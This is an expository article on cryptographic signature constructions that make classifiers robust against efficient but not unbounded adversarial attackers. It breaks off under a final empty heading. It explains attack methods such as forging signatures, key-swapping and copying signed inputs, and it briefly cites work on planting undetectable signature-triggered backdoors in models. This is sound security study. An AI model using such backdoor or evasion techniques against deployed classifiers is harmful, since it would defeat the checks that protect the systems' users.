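# Digital-signature constructions that separate robustness against efficient attackers from robustness against unbounded attackers

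## What does it mean for a classifier to be robust only against efficient attackers?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. Many trained classifiers do well on ordinary inputs but fail on inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to cause an error. Proofs of adversarial robustness, meaning resistance to such attacks, have mostly allowed the attacker unlimited computing power. Much of cryptography, by contrast, is secure only against attackers with realistic computing power. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) applies this weaker standard to machine learning. It constructs classification tasks in which every input comes with a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can feasibly produce. A classifier that checks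 the signature resists every attacker with realistic computing power, but an attacker with unlimited power can forge a signature and fool it.

### Risk, adversarial examples and the budget

A classification task consists of a set of possible inputs, a set of labels, and a probability distribution over pairs of an input and its correct label. The risk of a classifier is the probability that it errs on a pair drawn from this distribution. An adversarial example is an altered input, close to a legitimate one, on which the classifier errs. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on robust neural networks, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) trace the modern study of adversarial examples to two groups. Biggio and colleagues treated the search for a damaging change as a minimisation problem, and Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same fragility in deep image classifiers and coined the term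 "adversarial examples". Brau and colleagues add that such changes take fairly little computation to find but rarely occur by chance. An attacker therefore has to use some computation to search for them.

The usual measure of closeness between two bit strings is the Hamming distance, the number of positions in which they differ. The attacker's budget is the largest distance allowed between the original input and the altered one.

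In a toy task, inputs are strings of five bits, the true label is the majority bit, and the distribution produces 00000 and 11111 equally often. A classifier that outputs the first bit has zero risk, but an attacker with a budget of 1 defeats it every time. For example, changing 11111 to 01111 flips the output to 0, although four of the five bits are still 1. A second classifier, which outputs the majority bit, withstands a budget of 2. With a budget of 3, the attacker can change 11111 to 00011, and the output becomes 0.

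This attack succeeds under the original-label rule because the output differs from the label of the original input. It fails under the error-region rule, which requires the output to differ from the true label of the changed input, because the majority of 00011 is 0. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) calls the two notions "corrupted instance" and "error region", while *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) calls them "constant in the ball" and "exact in the ball". When the label is the parity of the bits (whether the number of ones is odd or even), a single flip always changes the true label, so one flip defeats even a perfect classifier under the original-label rule, though no attack can defeat it under the error-region rule. The rules agree when small changes to the input don't affect the true label,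 as people generally assume for photographs. Garg and colleagues use the original-label rule, and this choice affects which classifiers an unbounded attacker can defeat.

### The security game

Cryptographers usually define security through a game between a challenger, who runs the system, and an attacker, who tries to break it. Garg and colleagues define robust learning in the same way. The game has three steps:

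1. The challenger draws a number of independent labelled examples from the task's distribution and runs a learning algorithm on them. The result is a classifier $h$.
2. The challenger draws one more example, an input $x$ with label $y$, and gives both to the attacker.
3. The attacker may query $h$ on any inputs and may draw fresh examples from the distribution. It then outputs a string $x'$.

The attacker knows the correct label and can test inputs on the classifier before submitting its final one. By default, it sees only the classifier's outputs. In a stronger version of the game, the attacker would also see the classifier's internal description.

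Instead of a label, the classifier may output a special symbol, ⋆, to reject an input that looks tampered with. If the attacker changes the input, it wins when $x'$ lies within the budget $b$ of $x$ and $h(x')$ is neither $y$ nor ⋆. If the attacker returns $x$ unchanged, it wins whenever $h(x)$ differs from $y$, so a rejection counts as a wrong answer in this case.

The split exists because rejecting a changed input is a correct detection, so the attack fails, while rejecting an untouched input is a false alarm that leaves the user without a label. Suppose a classifier rejects 5% of clean inputs, labels the rest correctly, and never mislabels an altered input. Its ordinary risk is 5%. If the three conditions applied to untouched inputs as well, no attacker could win, and the classifier's risk under attack would be zero, lower than its ordinary risk. With the split, an attacker who changes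 nothing wins 5% of the time, and the risk under attack can never fall below the ordinary risk.

### Adversarial risk and the separation

The adversarial risk of a classifier is the winning probability of the best attacker in some class $\mathcal{A}$:

$$\mathrm{AdvRisk}_{\mathcal{A}}(h) = \sup_{A \in \mathcal{A}} \Pr[A \text{ wins}].$$

If $\mathcal{A}$ contains every attacker that respects the budget $b$, however long it computes, the adversarial risk is against unbounded attackers and is written $\mathrm{AdvRisk}_{b}(h)$. If $\mathcal{A}$ contains only those that are also circuits of size at most $s$, the risk is written $\mathrm{AdvRisk}_{b,s}(h)$. A circuit here is a network of logic gates, some of which may query the classifier, and its size is the number of gates.

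An attacker is efficient if its size stays below some polynomial in $n$, a parameter that sets the length of the inputs. The definition therefore applies to a family of tasks, one for each $n$, and limits how fast the attacker's size can grow with $n$. Doubling $n$ multiplies $n^3$ by eight, but it squares $2^n$. A probability is called negligible if it eventually falls below $1/n^c$ for every fixed exponent $c$, so $2^{-n}$ is negligible and $1/n^{10}$ is not. Security definitions have to allow attackers a small chance of success because any attacker may guess a secret key by luck. An efficient attacker can't gain much by repeating its attempt, because a negligible chance of success stays negligible over a polynomial number of attempts.

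Garg and colleagues call a classifier computationally robust with risk at most $R$ against budget $b$ if, for every polynomial $s$, there is a negligible function such that

$$\mathrm{AdvRisk}_{b,s}(h) \le R(n) + \mathrm{negl}(n).$$

A separation is a task and a budget $b$ for which a classifier $h$ has low adversarial risk against efficient attackers but high adversarial risk against unbounded ones. In symbols, $\mathrm{AdvRisk}_{b,s}(h) \le \alpha + \mathrm{negl}(n)$ for every polynomial limit $s$ on the attacker's computation, while $\mathrm{AdvRisk}_{b}(h) \ge \beta$ for some $\beta$ well above $\alpha$.

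Polynomial size is a coarse standard for efficiency, since an attacker of size $n^{50}$ counts as efficient even though nobody could build one for inputs of any interesting length. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, use a finer standard by bounding attacker and defender with explicit circuit sizes. Their results depend on whether one side has roughly the square of the other's resources.

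High-dimensional inputs don't provide a separation by themselves. There are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ ways to change exactly ten bits of a 1,000-bit input, far too many to try one by one, but an attacker seldom has to. In the toy task above, anyone who notices that the first classifier reads only the first bit finds the attack immediately, and would find it just as fast if the strings were a million bits long. A large space of possible changes can make attacks hard to find, but proving a separation also requires showing that no efficient shortcut through the space exists. Garg and colleagues use cryptography for this step.

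### Impossible to attack, or infeasible

The established way to prove robustness is certification. Brau and colleagues define it as a guarantee, computable on the deployed model, that no change below a stated size can alter the outcome beyond a tolerance. For a classifier $f$ and a distance $\varepsilon$, this means that every $x'$ within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ satisfies $f(x') = f(x)$. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) likewise treats verification as a proof that no adversarial input exists within the given distance. The attacker's running time does not enter into the condition at all. If there is nothing to find, computing power is no help in finding it. (The guarantee covers stability only. If the classifier is wrong at $x$, it stays wrong all around $x$.)

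A classifier that is robust only against efficient attackers still has adversarial examples within the perturbation budget, perhaps next to almost every input, and an unbounded attacker would find them. The guarantee is only that an efficient attacker's probability of success exceeds the base risk $R$ by at most a negligible amount.

Robustness against efficient attackers is still a good deal stronger than surviving a round of tests. Brau and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in which researchers propose a defence and show that it works against known attacks, and then stronger or better-tuned attacks weaken it. A computational guarantee covers every efficient attack, including ones nobody has invented yet, but it holds only if some mathematical problem is really as hard as cryptographers believe.

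Garg and colleagues have the precedent of encryption in mind. No method that uses a short key to encrypt a much longer message is secure against an unbounded eavesdropper. A 128-bit key has $2^{128}$ possible values, so an eavesdropper who decrypts the intercepted text under each of them obtains at most $2^{128}$ candidate messages. If the message is a million bits long, there were $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possibilities before the search, which eliminates nearly all of them, and often only one of the remaining candidates makes sense. Cryptographers accept that this attack exists because an efficient eavesdropper cannot try all the keys.

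Researchers wanted to do the same for classifiers before the signature constructions appeared. In *Cryptography & Machine Learning*, a 2018 lecture to cryptographers, Goldwasser described building models in which causing a misclassification requires a cryptographically hard task as a "Holy Grail", and listed defence against adversarial examples among the problems that cryptography was not yet addressing. A year later, Garg and colleagues wrote that before their own result there had been no provable evidence that computational hardness could help with robust learning.

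### Digital signatures

A digital signature lets anyone check that a message comes from the holder of a particular secret key and that nobody has altered it since. It does not hide the message, which travels in the open with the signature attached. As Kalai (2025), in *Lecture 9*, sets out for students at MIT, a signature scheme consists of three efficient algorithms:

- Key generation produces a signing key, which its owner keeps secret, and a verification key, which the owner publishes.
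- Signing takes the signing key and a message and produces a signature.
- Verification takes the verification key, a message and a signature, and accepts or rejects.

Verification must always accept an honestly made signature. Security is again defined by a game. The attacker receives the verification key and may request signatures on messages of its choice, choosing each message after seeing the earlier signatures. It wins if it produces a forgery, which is a valid signature on a message it never asked to have signed. The scheme is unforgeable if every efficient attacker wins with at most negligible probability. Garg and colleagues need only one-time security, a weaker property in which the attacker may make just one request. Under their definition, a second valid signature on the same message does not count as a forgery.

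No digital-signature scheme is secure against an unbounded attacker. Every message has at least one valid signature, since the honest signer could produce one, and the verification key is public. An attacker with unlimited time can therefore try every string of the right length until one passes verification. Forgeries exist but efficient attackers cannot find them, and a separation requires the same of a classifier's adversarial examples.

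The oldest signature scheme is simple enough to work through by hand. According to Lamport's *Constructing Digital Signatures from a One Way Function* (1979), Whitfield Diffie described the problem of signing a document around 1975, and Lamport proposed a solution on the spot. The scheme needs a one-way function $f$, which is easy to compute and hard to invert.

To prepare to sign a two-bit message, the signer picks four long random strings: $r_{1,0}$ and $r_{1,1}$ for the first bit, and $r_{2,0}$ and $r_{2,1}$ for the second. These form the signing key. The verification key is the list of their images $f(r_{1,0})$, $f(r_{1,1})$, $f(r_{2,0})$, $f(r_{2,1})$. To sign the message 10, the signer reveals $r_{1,1}$, because the first bit is 1, and $r_{2,0}$, because the second bit is 0. The verifier applies $f$ to both strings and compares the results with the second and third entries of the published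 list.

An attacker who has seen this signature and wants to sign any other message lacks at least one string:

| Message to forge | Strings required | Strings still secret |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | $r_{1,1}$ and $r_{2,1}$ | $r_{2,1}$ |
| 00 | $r_{1,0}$ and $r_{2,0}$ | $r_{1,0}$ |
| 01 | $r_{1,0}$ and $r_{2,1}$ | both |

For each missing string, the attacker has the image under $f$ and must find an input that produces it, which is hard if $f$ is one-way. The proof is a reduction, a way of using any successful forger to invert $f$. Suppose an efficient attacker forges with probability $\varepsilon$. Someone who wants to invert $f$ at $y$ places $y$ in a random position of the verification key and generates the other three entries normally. The attacker cannot distinguish this key from an ordinary one. Its forged message differs from the signed one in at least one bit, so the forgery contains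 at least one string that the signer never revealed. With probability at least 1/4, that string belongs to the planted position and is therefore an inverse of $y$. The inversion thus succeeds with probability at least $\varepsilon/4$. For messages of $n$ bits, the same argument gives $\varepsilon/(2n)$, the bound that Kalai derives. Since no efficient algorithm inverts $f$ with more than negligible probability, $\varepsilon$ must also be negligible.

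Each key can safely sign only one message. If the signer also signs 01 with the same key, all four strings become public and anyone can sign any message. Garg (2026) notes in *Authenticated Encryption & Digital Signatures* that, for longer messages, signatures on the all-zeros and all-ones messages together expose the whole signing key.

The scheme also has long keys and signatures. If the random strings and their images are 256 bits each, a two-bit message needs a 1,024-bit verification key and a 512-bit signature. Length matters when signatures are part of a classifier's input, because when an attacker replaces the old signature with a forged one, every bit that differs counts toward the limit on how much the attacker can change the input. Garg and colleagues therefore use schemes with much shorter signatures.

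### Error-correcting codes

The other tool, an error-correcting code, protects data against a limited number of changes. Its encoding algorithm turns a message into a longer codeword, and its decoding algorithm recovers the message even if some of the codeword's bits have been flipped. The code's rate is the length of the message divided by the length of the codeword. Its error rate is the fraction of the codeword's bits that can be flipped, in any positions, without preventing recovery. For example, a code with rate 1/4 and error rate 1/20 encodes 250 bits as 1,000 and can correct up to 50 flipped bits.

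Correcting errors in any positions is harder than correcting random ones. The most obvious code, which writes every bit three times and decodes by majority vote, copes well with scattered random noise. But an attacker can destroy a bit by flipping two of its three copies, so the code is guaranteed to correct only one flip, however long the message is. Garg and colleagues instead use codes whose rate and fraction of correctable errors both stay above fixed positive constants at every length. When the verification key is part of the input, they encode it with such a code, so that an attacker cannot replace it without changing a constant fraction of the encoded bits. This protection depends only on how many bits the attacker flips, so it holds equally against efficient and unbounded attackers, and the signature is the only part of the design that unlimited computing power can break.

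## How does a signature protect a classifier that is easy to fool?

Garg and colleagues leave the easily fooled classifier unchanged and put a signature check in front of it. Inputs that pass the check go to the classifier, and all others are rejected. An efficient attacker may know which altered image would fool the classifier, but it can't produce the signature that image needs to pass the check.

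### The rejecting construction

The construction starts from any base task whose inputs are strings of $d$ bits, and any classifier $h$ for that task. Let $\alpha$ be the risk of $h$. The following procedure produces one example of the signed task:

1. Draw an input $x$ and its label $y$ from the base task.
2. Generate a new signing key $\mathsf{sk}$ and verification key $\mathsf{vk}$.
3. Sign $x$ with $\mathsf{sk}$. Call the signature $\sigma$ and its length $\ell(n)$.
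4. Encode $\mathsf{vk}$ with an error-correcting code. Call the resulting codeword $[\mathsf{vk}]$ and its length $n$.
5. Output $(x, \sigma, [\mathsf{vk}])$ as the input, with $y$ as its label.

The signing key does not appear in the example and is not used to sign anything else. The input includes the verification key so that a learner needs only ordinary examples, and the encoding prevents an attacker from replacing it.

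The new classifier $h_n$ receives three strings, which an attacker may have altered. It decodes the third to get a verification key, uses that key to check the second as a signature on the first, and then either applies the old classifier or rejects:

$$h_n(x, \sigma, c) = \begin{cases} h(x) & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature on } x \text{ under } \mathrm{Decode}(c), \\ \star & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

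Nothing in $h_n$ is secret, because the decoding and verification algorithms are public and the key comes with the input. Anyone who can train a classifier for the base task can therefore build one for the signed task by ignoring the signatures and keys during training and adding the signature check afterwards.

The check always passes on untouched inputs because verification accepts every honest signature. So $h_n$ outputs $h(x)$ on all of them and has risk exactly $\alpha$.

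### What Theorem 8 states

The main result about this construction is Theorem 8 in the 2019 paper, which Garg and colleagues renumbered as Theorem 6 when they published it in 2020. It has one part for each kind of attacker. Let $\mathsf{er}$ be the error rate of the code, so that the decoder can undo up to $\mathsf{er} \cdot n$ flipped bits in the codeword. For every polynomial limit $s$ on the attacker's size, there is a negligible function such that

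$$\mathrm{AdvRisk}_{\mathsf{er} \cdot n,\, s}(h_n) \le \alpha + \mathrm{negl}(n).$$

For every budget $b$, unbounded attackers satisfy

$$\mathrm{AdvRisk}_{b + \ell(n)}(h_n) \ge \mathrm{AdvRisk}_{b}(h).$$

The right-hand side of the second inequality refers to the base task, which has no signatures. The inequality means that an unbounded attacker does at least as well against the signed classifier as against the original one, provided that its budget grows by the length of a signature.

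The base task stays fixed as $n$ grows. Garg and colleagues choose a scheme whose signature length $\ell(n)$ is at most a power of $\log n$, so the unbounded attacker's budget of $b + \ell(n)$ bits becomes a vanishing fraction of the $\mathsf{er} \cdot n$ bits that an efficient attacker can change without fooling the classifier.

An extreme case is the classifier that outputs the first bit in the five-bit majority task. It has zero risk, but flipping one bit always fools it. Once signatures are added, efficient attackers succeed with only negligible probability, while an unbounded attacker with a budget of $1 + \ell(n)$ always succeeds.

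Theorem 8 applies only to the classifier $h_n$. It does not establish the stronger claim by Gluch and colleagues that, in this construction, no classifier is robust against unbounded attackers.

### Turning an efficient attack into a forgery

The first half of the proof is a reduction. Suppose an efficient attacker $A$ plays against $h_n$ with budget $\mathsf{er} \cdot n$. The proof uses $A$ to build a forger $F$, which plays the signature game against a challenger who holds the signing key:

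1. $F$ draws $(x, y)$ from the base task and asks the challenger to sign $x$. This is its only request. It now has $\mathsf{vk}$, $x$ and a valid signature $\sigma$.
2. $F$ encodes $\mathsf{vk}$ and gives $A$ the input $(x, \sigma, [\mathsf{vk}])$ and the label $y$. These have the same distribution as a real example of the signed task, so $A$ wins as often as it would in the real game.
3. When $A$ queries the classifier, $F$ computes the answer. When $A$ wants another example, $F$ draws one from the base task and signs it with a new key pair of its own.
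4. $A$ outputs $(x', \sigma', c')$, and $F$ submits $\sigma'$ as a signature on $x'$.

$F$ is efficient only if the third step is efficient. Garg and colleagues therefore assume that small circuits can compute $h$ and sample from the base task. Without this assumption, the signature scheme must stay secure even against attackers who are given the ability to do both.

$A$ flipped at most $\mathsf{er} \cdot n$ bits in total, so the codeword contains at most that many errors and the decoder still recovers $\mathsf{vk}$. The classifier therefore checks $\sigma'$ under the key that the challenger generated.

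If $x' = x$, the classifier outputs either $h(x)$ or a rejection. Rejecting a changed input does not count as a win for the attacker $A$, so $A$ wins only if $h(x) \ne y$, which happens with probability $\alpha$ over the choice of example.

If $x' \ne x$, then $A$ wins only if the input passes the check. In that case $\sigma'$ is a valid signature on a message that the challenger never signed, and $F$ has its forgery. Putting the two cases together,

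$$\Pr[A \text{ wins}] \le \Pr[h(x) \ne y] + \Pr[F \text{ forges}] = \alpha + \Pr[F \text{ forges}].$$

Since $F$ is efficient, the last term is negligible, which proves the first inequality.

Even when $x' = x$, the attacker can sometimes get a changed input accepted. In many schemes a message has several valid signatures, and it may be easy to turn one into another, which ordinary unforgeability does not count as forgery. An attacker could then replace $\sigma$ with a second valid signature on the same $x$, and the check would pass. The attacker gains nothing from this, because $h$ depends only on $x$ and gives the same output as before. If that output is wrong, the attacker would have succeeded without changing the input. The construction therefore needs only ordinary unforgeability, not the stronger property that rules out second signatures.

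The same proof shows somewhat more than Theorem 8 states, although Garg and colleagues do not say so. It uses the limit on the budget only once, to show that the decoder recovers the right key. An efficient attacker could therefore change every bit of $x$ and $\sigma$ and still not win, as long as the decoder could still recover the key from the altered codeword. The proof also holds if the attacker sees the full internal description of $h_n$, since $F$ has that description and can provide it.

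The reduction also loses nothing. If $A$ wins with probability $\alpha + \varepsilon$, then $F$ forges with probability at least $\varepsilon$, whereas the proof for Lamport's scheme lost a factor of $2n$. This matters for keys of a fixed size, for which "negligible" has no meaning. Garg and colleagues remark that one can instead state a concrete bound for attackers of a given size. By the reduction, such an attacker's winning probability exceeds $\alpha$ by at most the success probability of the best forger of slightly larger size.

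### Finding a signature by exhaustive search

For the second half of the proof, consider an unbounded attacker that receives $(x, \sigma, [\mathsf{vk}])$ and $y$. If $h(x) \ne y$, it returns the input unchanged and wins. Otherwise it proceeds as follows:

1. It goes through all strings within distance $b$ of $x$ until it finds an $x'$ that $h$ mislabels, meaning that $h(x')$ is neither $y$ nor a rejection. If there is none, it gives up.
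2. It decodes $\mathsf{vk}$ and tries all $2^{\ell(n)}$ possible signatures until one of them, $\sigma'$, passes verification for $x'$.
3. It outputs $(x', \sigma', [\mathsf{vk}])$.

The second step always succeeds because every message has at least one valid signature. The attacker changes at most $b$ bits of $x$, at most $\ell(n)$ bits of the signature, and none of the codeword, so it stays within a budget of $b + \ell(n)$. The classifier accepts the forged signature and outputs $h(x')$, which is wrong.

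This attacker wins on every example where an unbounded attacker with budget $b$ could have beaten $h$ in the base task, which proves the second inequality. The argument uses no hardness assumption and would hold for any signature scheme with signatures of length $\ell(n)$.

Even an attacker with limited computing power can often find $x'$ easily in practice. *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that tries to change as few input values as possible. Finding the true minimum is NP-hard, so the attack replaces the count of changed values with a smooth approximation and minimises that by gradient descent. The paper reports that the attack consistently reached a 100% success rate on 18 image classifiers, many of them trained to resist attacks, once the budget was large enough. An efficient attacker with such a tool can therefore complete the first step, finding $x'$,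 but the signature stops it at the second.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from Garg and colleagues. The input $x$ is a 28-by-28 image of black or white pixels, so it has 784 bits. The classifier labels it correctly, and the nearest image that it mislabels differs from $x$ in 12 pixels. The signature has 384 bits and the verification key has 768, as in some signature schemes in use today. The code turns the key into a codeword of 8,192 bits and can correct errors in up to 819 of them, or 10%. The signed input has 9,360 bits in total.

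An unbounded attacker needs to flip at most 12 bits in the image and 384 in the signature, so a budget of 396 bits is enough. The guarantee against efficient attackers holds up to a budget of 819 bits. The separation therefore covers every budget from 396 to 819 bits.

Twelve flips is a realistic figure for an undefended network. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) reports tests of one that classifies handwritten digits after converting them to black and white. It labelled 98.5% of untouched images correctly. Attacks needed to change a median of 11 pixels to fool it, and its accuracy fell to 38% when they could change up to 12. If we take these results as the true probabilities, $\alpha$ is 1.5% and the adversarial risk at a budget of 12 is at least 62%. If someone signed this task with the sizes above, then for any budget in the window, efficient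 attackers would win 1.5% of the time, plus their chance of forging a signature, while unbounded attackers would win at least 62% of the time.

For the single image in the example, the outcome depends on the budget as follows:

| Budget in bits | Efficient attacker | Unbounded attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | cannot win | cannot win |
| 12 to 395 | wins only by forging | wins if a valid signature is close enough |
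| 396 to 819 | wins only by forging | always wins |
| 820 to about 3,700 | no guarantee | always wins |
| above about 3,700 | wins with a key of its own | always wins |

An attacker who makes fewer than 12 flips cannot fool the classifier, even with unlimited computing power. A valid signature would only get the classifier to label the image, and it labels such images correctly.

For budgets between 12 and 395 bits, Theorem 8 does not guarantee a successful attack, but one may well exist. The figure of 396 allows for a forged signature that differs from the old one in all 384 positions, which is very unlikely. If the forged signature resembles an unrelated random string, it typically differs in about 192 positions, and in no more than 208 about 95% of the time. An unbounded attacker with a budget of 220 bits would then usually succeed. Unbounded attackers therefore probably gain an advantage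 over efficient ones at budgets well below 396 bits.

Above 819 bits, the attacker can damage the codeword beyond repair, and the first half of the proof no longer holds. With a large enough budget, the attacker can also use a simple, efficient attack. It generates a new key pair, signs the altered image with the new signing key, and changes the codeword until it decodes to the new verification key. In a typical code, the codewords of two unrelated keys differ in about half of their 8,192 positions, or 4,096. The decoder will correct the last 819 differences, so the attacker has to flip about 3,277 bits of the codeword. Adding 12 for the image and up to 384 for the signature gives a total of roughly 3,700. For budgets between 820 bits and this total, the theorem guarantees no protection, but the attacker can't flip enough bits to carry out this attack.

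The window exists only if $b + \ell(n) \le \mathsf{er} \cdot n$. In the example, a signature longer than 807 bits would eliminate it, because the unbounded attack could then need a larger budget than the guarantee against efficient attackers covers. A longer codeword with the same error rate would widen the window. For instance, doubling the codeword to 16,384 bits would raise the upper end to 1,638 and leave the lower end at 396.

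### One flipped bit is enough to cause a rejection

Theorem 8 protects against wrong labels but doesn't guarantee that the user gets a label. If an attacker changes only one bit of the image, the old signature almost certainly becomes invalid, and the classifier rejects the input. (If the signature stayed valid with more than negligible probability, flipping a bit would be an easy way to forge.) An attacker can therefore deny the user an answer with a budget of 1 and almost no computation, although a rejection counts as a loss for the attacker in the game.

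Accidental damage has the same effect. Suppose noise flips each bit of the signed image independently with probability 0.1%, and any flip in the image or the signature makes verification fail. The image and signature together have 1,168 bits, so the probability that none of them flips is $0.999^{1168}$, or about 31%. The signed classifier would reject about 69% of inputs, even though the noise changes less than one pixel per image on average.

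Research on detecting attacks commonly applies no penalty when a classifier rejects a changed input. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, applies this rule to detectors, which are classifiers with the option to reject. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) object to the rule in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*. (Jha co-wrote both this paper and the one that introduced the signature construction.) They grant that a self-driving car is often safer with no answer than with a wrong one. But if its classifier rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign, the car may be unable to decide how to react and may need a human to step in. They count this denial of service as a harm.

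They also show that the usual rule can hide serious weaknesses. One existing defence for handwritten digits rejected only 1.82% of clean images and scored 75.5% on the standard measure against changes of up to 0.4 per pixel. Yet changes of at most 0.02 per pixel could make it reject 99.3% of the test images.

Chen and colleagues propose assigning a loss to each rejection. The loss is highest for an unchanged input and never increases as the change gets larger. In one version it falls linearly, so that with a budget $\varepsilon$, rejecting an input after a change of size $r$ gives a loss of $1 - r/\varepsilon$, while a wrong label always gives a loss of 1. They don't apply this to signed inputs, but the same formula can be used. With a budget of 12, an attacker who flips one bit of a signed image causes a loss of $1 - 1/12$, or about 0.92. The unsigned digit classifier had an error rate of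 62% under the attacks with that budget, which is a loss of 0.62. By this measure, the signature makes the classifier worse. Whether that is the right measure depends on the application. If the sender can transmit the image again, a rejection does little harm, and the user notices it, unlike a wrong label.

Tramèr's main theorem turns any detector that is robust at distance $\varepsilon$ into a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance $\varepsilon/2$. When the detector rejects an input, the new classifier searches for any accepted input within $\varepsilon/2$ and outputs that input's label. This search is generally infeasible, so the theorem doesn't usually give a practical way to recover the missing labels. Tramèr uses it to compare claims about robustness.

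For the signed classifier, the method fails even with unlimited time. In the worked example, $\varepsilon$ is 819 and the search covers a radius of 409 bits. If an attacker flips one bit, the original input is within that radius, but so is a mislabelled image with a forged signature, at most 397 bits away, and the search may return either. Tramèr's proof requires that no mislabelled input within the budget passes the check, whereas the signature only keeps efficient attackers from finding such an input. Tramèr notes that the theorem does not apply to results based on computational hardness, such as those of Garg and colleagues.

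A much smaller search does work, and its safety follows from the proof of Theorem 8, though neither paper describes it. After a rejection, the classifier could try undoing every single flip and every pair of flips in the image and signature. In the example, this takes 1,168 checks for single flips and 681,528 for pairs, which a computer can manage. If a candidate passes, it almost certainly contains the original image, because otherwise the attacker and the search together would be an efficient forger. The classifier can safely output the label that $h$ gives to the recovered image. This restores availability against one or two flips, but the number of candidates grows too quickly for the method to handle many more.

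## Where do the keys have to be?

A signature check needs a verification key, and the rejecting construction puts a new, encoded key into every input. Putting the key elsewhere changes what the learner has to know, who can produce examples and which attacks work. The bit counts below continue the worked example, which has a 784-bit image that lies 12 flips from the nearest mislabelled one, a 384-bit signature and a 768-bit verification key.

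### A fixed key given to the classifier

Garg and colleagues start with the simplest arrangement, in which the task designer generates one key pair, signs every image with its signing key, and gives the learner the verification key as a public parameter. An input is then $(x, \sigma)$, which takes 1,168 bits instead of 9,360. The verification key is part of the classifier, so changes to the input cannot affect the key.

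An attacker who reads the verification key out of the classifier gains nothing, because the key can be used to check signatures but not to make them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) uses the same property to attack a classifier rather than defend it. It adds a signature check to the classifier so that an input with a valid signature triggers whatever output the backdoor's owner wants.

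Garg and colleagues have two objections to the fixed key. The first is that a learning problem is usually defined so that the learner receives only samples, and the learner can't feasibly build the signature check without also receiving the verification key. A definition that let the designer pass on extra information, such as the key, would also let the designer pass on a finished robust classifier, which would leave nothing to learn. This is true even though the key gives the learner much less than a classifier would, since it contains no information about the labels.

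The second objection is that the data are not publicly samplable, meaning that people without the signing key cannot generate examples. A program that samples images and signs them must contain the signing key, so publishing the program would let any attacker sign.

Public samplability matters partly because it lets anyone run the security game. Garg and colleagues note that robustness is then "falsifiable", a term they take from the cryptographer Moni Naor. This means that someone who claims to have broken a classifier can prove it by winning a game that a polynomial-time challenger can run. Under a fixed key, the challenger needs either the signing key or a large enough stock of signed examples. Garg and colleagues' converse theorem, which derives computational hardness from a separation, also assumes an efficiently samplable distribution.

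The fixed key has a further problem, which they don't mention. If the task specifies one particular key pair for each $n$, some small circuit has the signing key wired into it and can forge any signature. Adversarial risk is measured against the best circuit of a given size, even if nobody knows how to find it. Drawing the key pair at random when the game begins, after the attacker is chosen, solves this. Gluch and colleagues define a task as a probability distribution over data distributions instead of a single data distribution. They give the same reason, that a circuit could store the answers to a single fixed task.

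Even with a random key, an efficient attacker may be able to win without forging a signature. The attacker can draw fresh examples during the game, and if the key is fixed, they all carry signatures that the classifier accepts. It can keep drawing until the classifier labels one differently from the original example, then submit a copy. The size of the perturbation is the number of bits in which the two examples differ.

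In the five-bit majority task, the only legitimate inputs are 00000 and 11111. An attacker who receives 11111 soon draws a signed 00000, and copying it takes five flips plus one for each signature bit that differs. An unbounded attacker who forges a signature for 01111 needs one flip plus a similar number for the signature. This saves about four flips, which is less than the ordinary random variation in how many signature bits differ.

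Copying an image of another digit takes more flips. If the closest one available differs in, for example, 100 pixels, copying takes about 292 flips, because two unrelated signatures differ in about 192 positions. An unbounded attacker typically needs about 204. Some separation remains, but the encoded fresh key protects against efficient attackers up to 819 flips.

### A fresh key in plain view

Generating a new key pair for each example and including the verification key in the input answers both of Garg and colleagues' objections. The learner needs only samples, and anyone can produce more by sampling an image, generating keys and signing. Each input is now $(x, \sigma, \mathsf{vk})$, which is 1,936 bits long.

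But the attacker can now change the key. In the key-swapping attack, the attacker signs a mislabelled image $x'$ with its own key and writes the matching verification key into the input. This took thousands of flips when the key was encoded. Without the encoding, two unrelated 768-bit keys differ in about 384 positions, so the attack typically takes $12 + 192 + 384 = 588$ flips, and never more than 1,164.

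Sometimes the attacker needs to replace only part of the key. In the two-bit version of Lamport's scheme, the message 10 has the signature $r_{1,1}, r_{2,0}$. To change the message to 11, the attacker picks a random string $s$, then replaces the last entry of the verification key with $f(s)$ and the second half of the signature with $s$. Each replacement flips about 128 of 256 bits. Including the message bit, the attacker flips about 257 of the input's 1,538 bits.

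Some signature schemes can be broken by flipping one bit of the verification key. One example, which is not in Garg and colleagues' paper, adds a bit to the front of the verification keys of any secure scheme. Key generation always sets this bit to 0. Verification works as before if the bit is 0 and accepts everything if it is 1. The new scheme is exactly as unforgeable as the old one, because the definition of unforgeability considers only honestly generated keys. But an attacker who changes the 12 pixels and flips the extra bit wins with 13 flips, without changing the signature. Ordinary unforgeability is therefore not enough to prove that a plain fresh key is safe, even for very small budgets.

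### A fresh key protected by a code

Garg and colleagues solve this with the encoding in the rejecting construction, which makes a dangerous key one bit away from the original harmless. In the scheme with the extra bit, changing that bit from 0 to 1 now takes more than 819 flips. Swapping in an unrelated key typically takes about 3,500.

The drawback is a longer input, most of which is the codeword. But the construction can use one-time signatures, because each key signs only one image. One-time signatures don't work with a fixed key, which has to sign many images.

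The sampling program also contains no secrets. Garg and colleagues mention a stronger attacker that can inspect the program as well as the classifier. With fresh keys, this attacker would find only public algorithms, whereas with a fixed key it would find the signing key.

With a fresh key, however, a valid signature doesn't show where an image came from. Anyone can generate a key pair and sign any image, and the classifier will accept the result. The defence works only because the attacker has to start from a given input and cannot move far from its codeword. With a fixed key, the classifier accepts only images that the key's holder has signed, even if an efficient attacker can change the input by any amount. Proposals to have cameras sign their pictures depend on the protection that a fixed key provides.

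### A fixed key that the learner finds in the data

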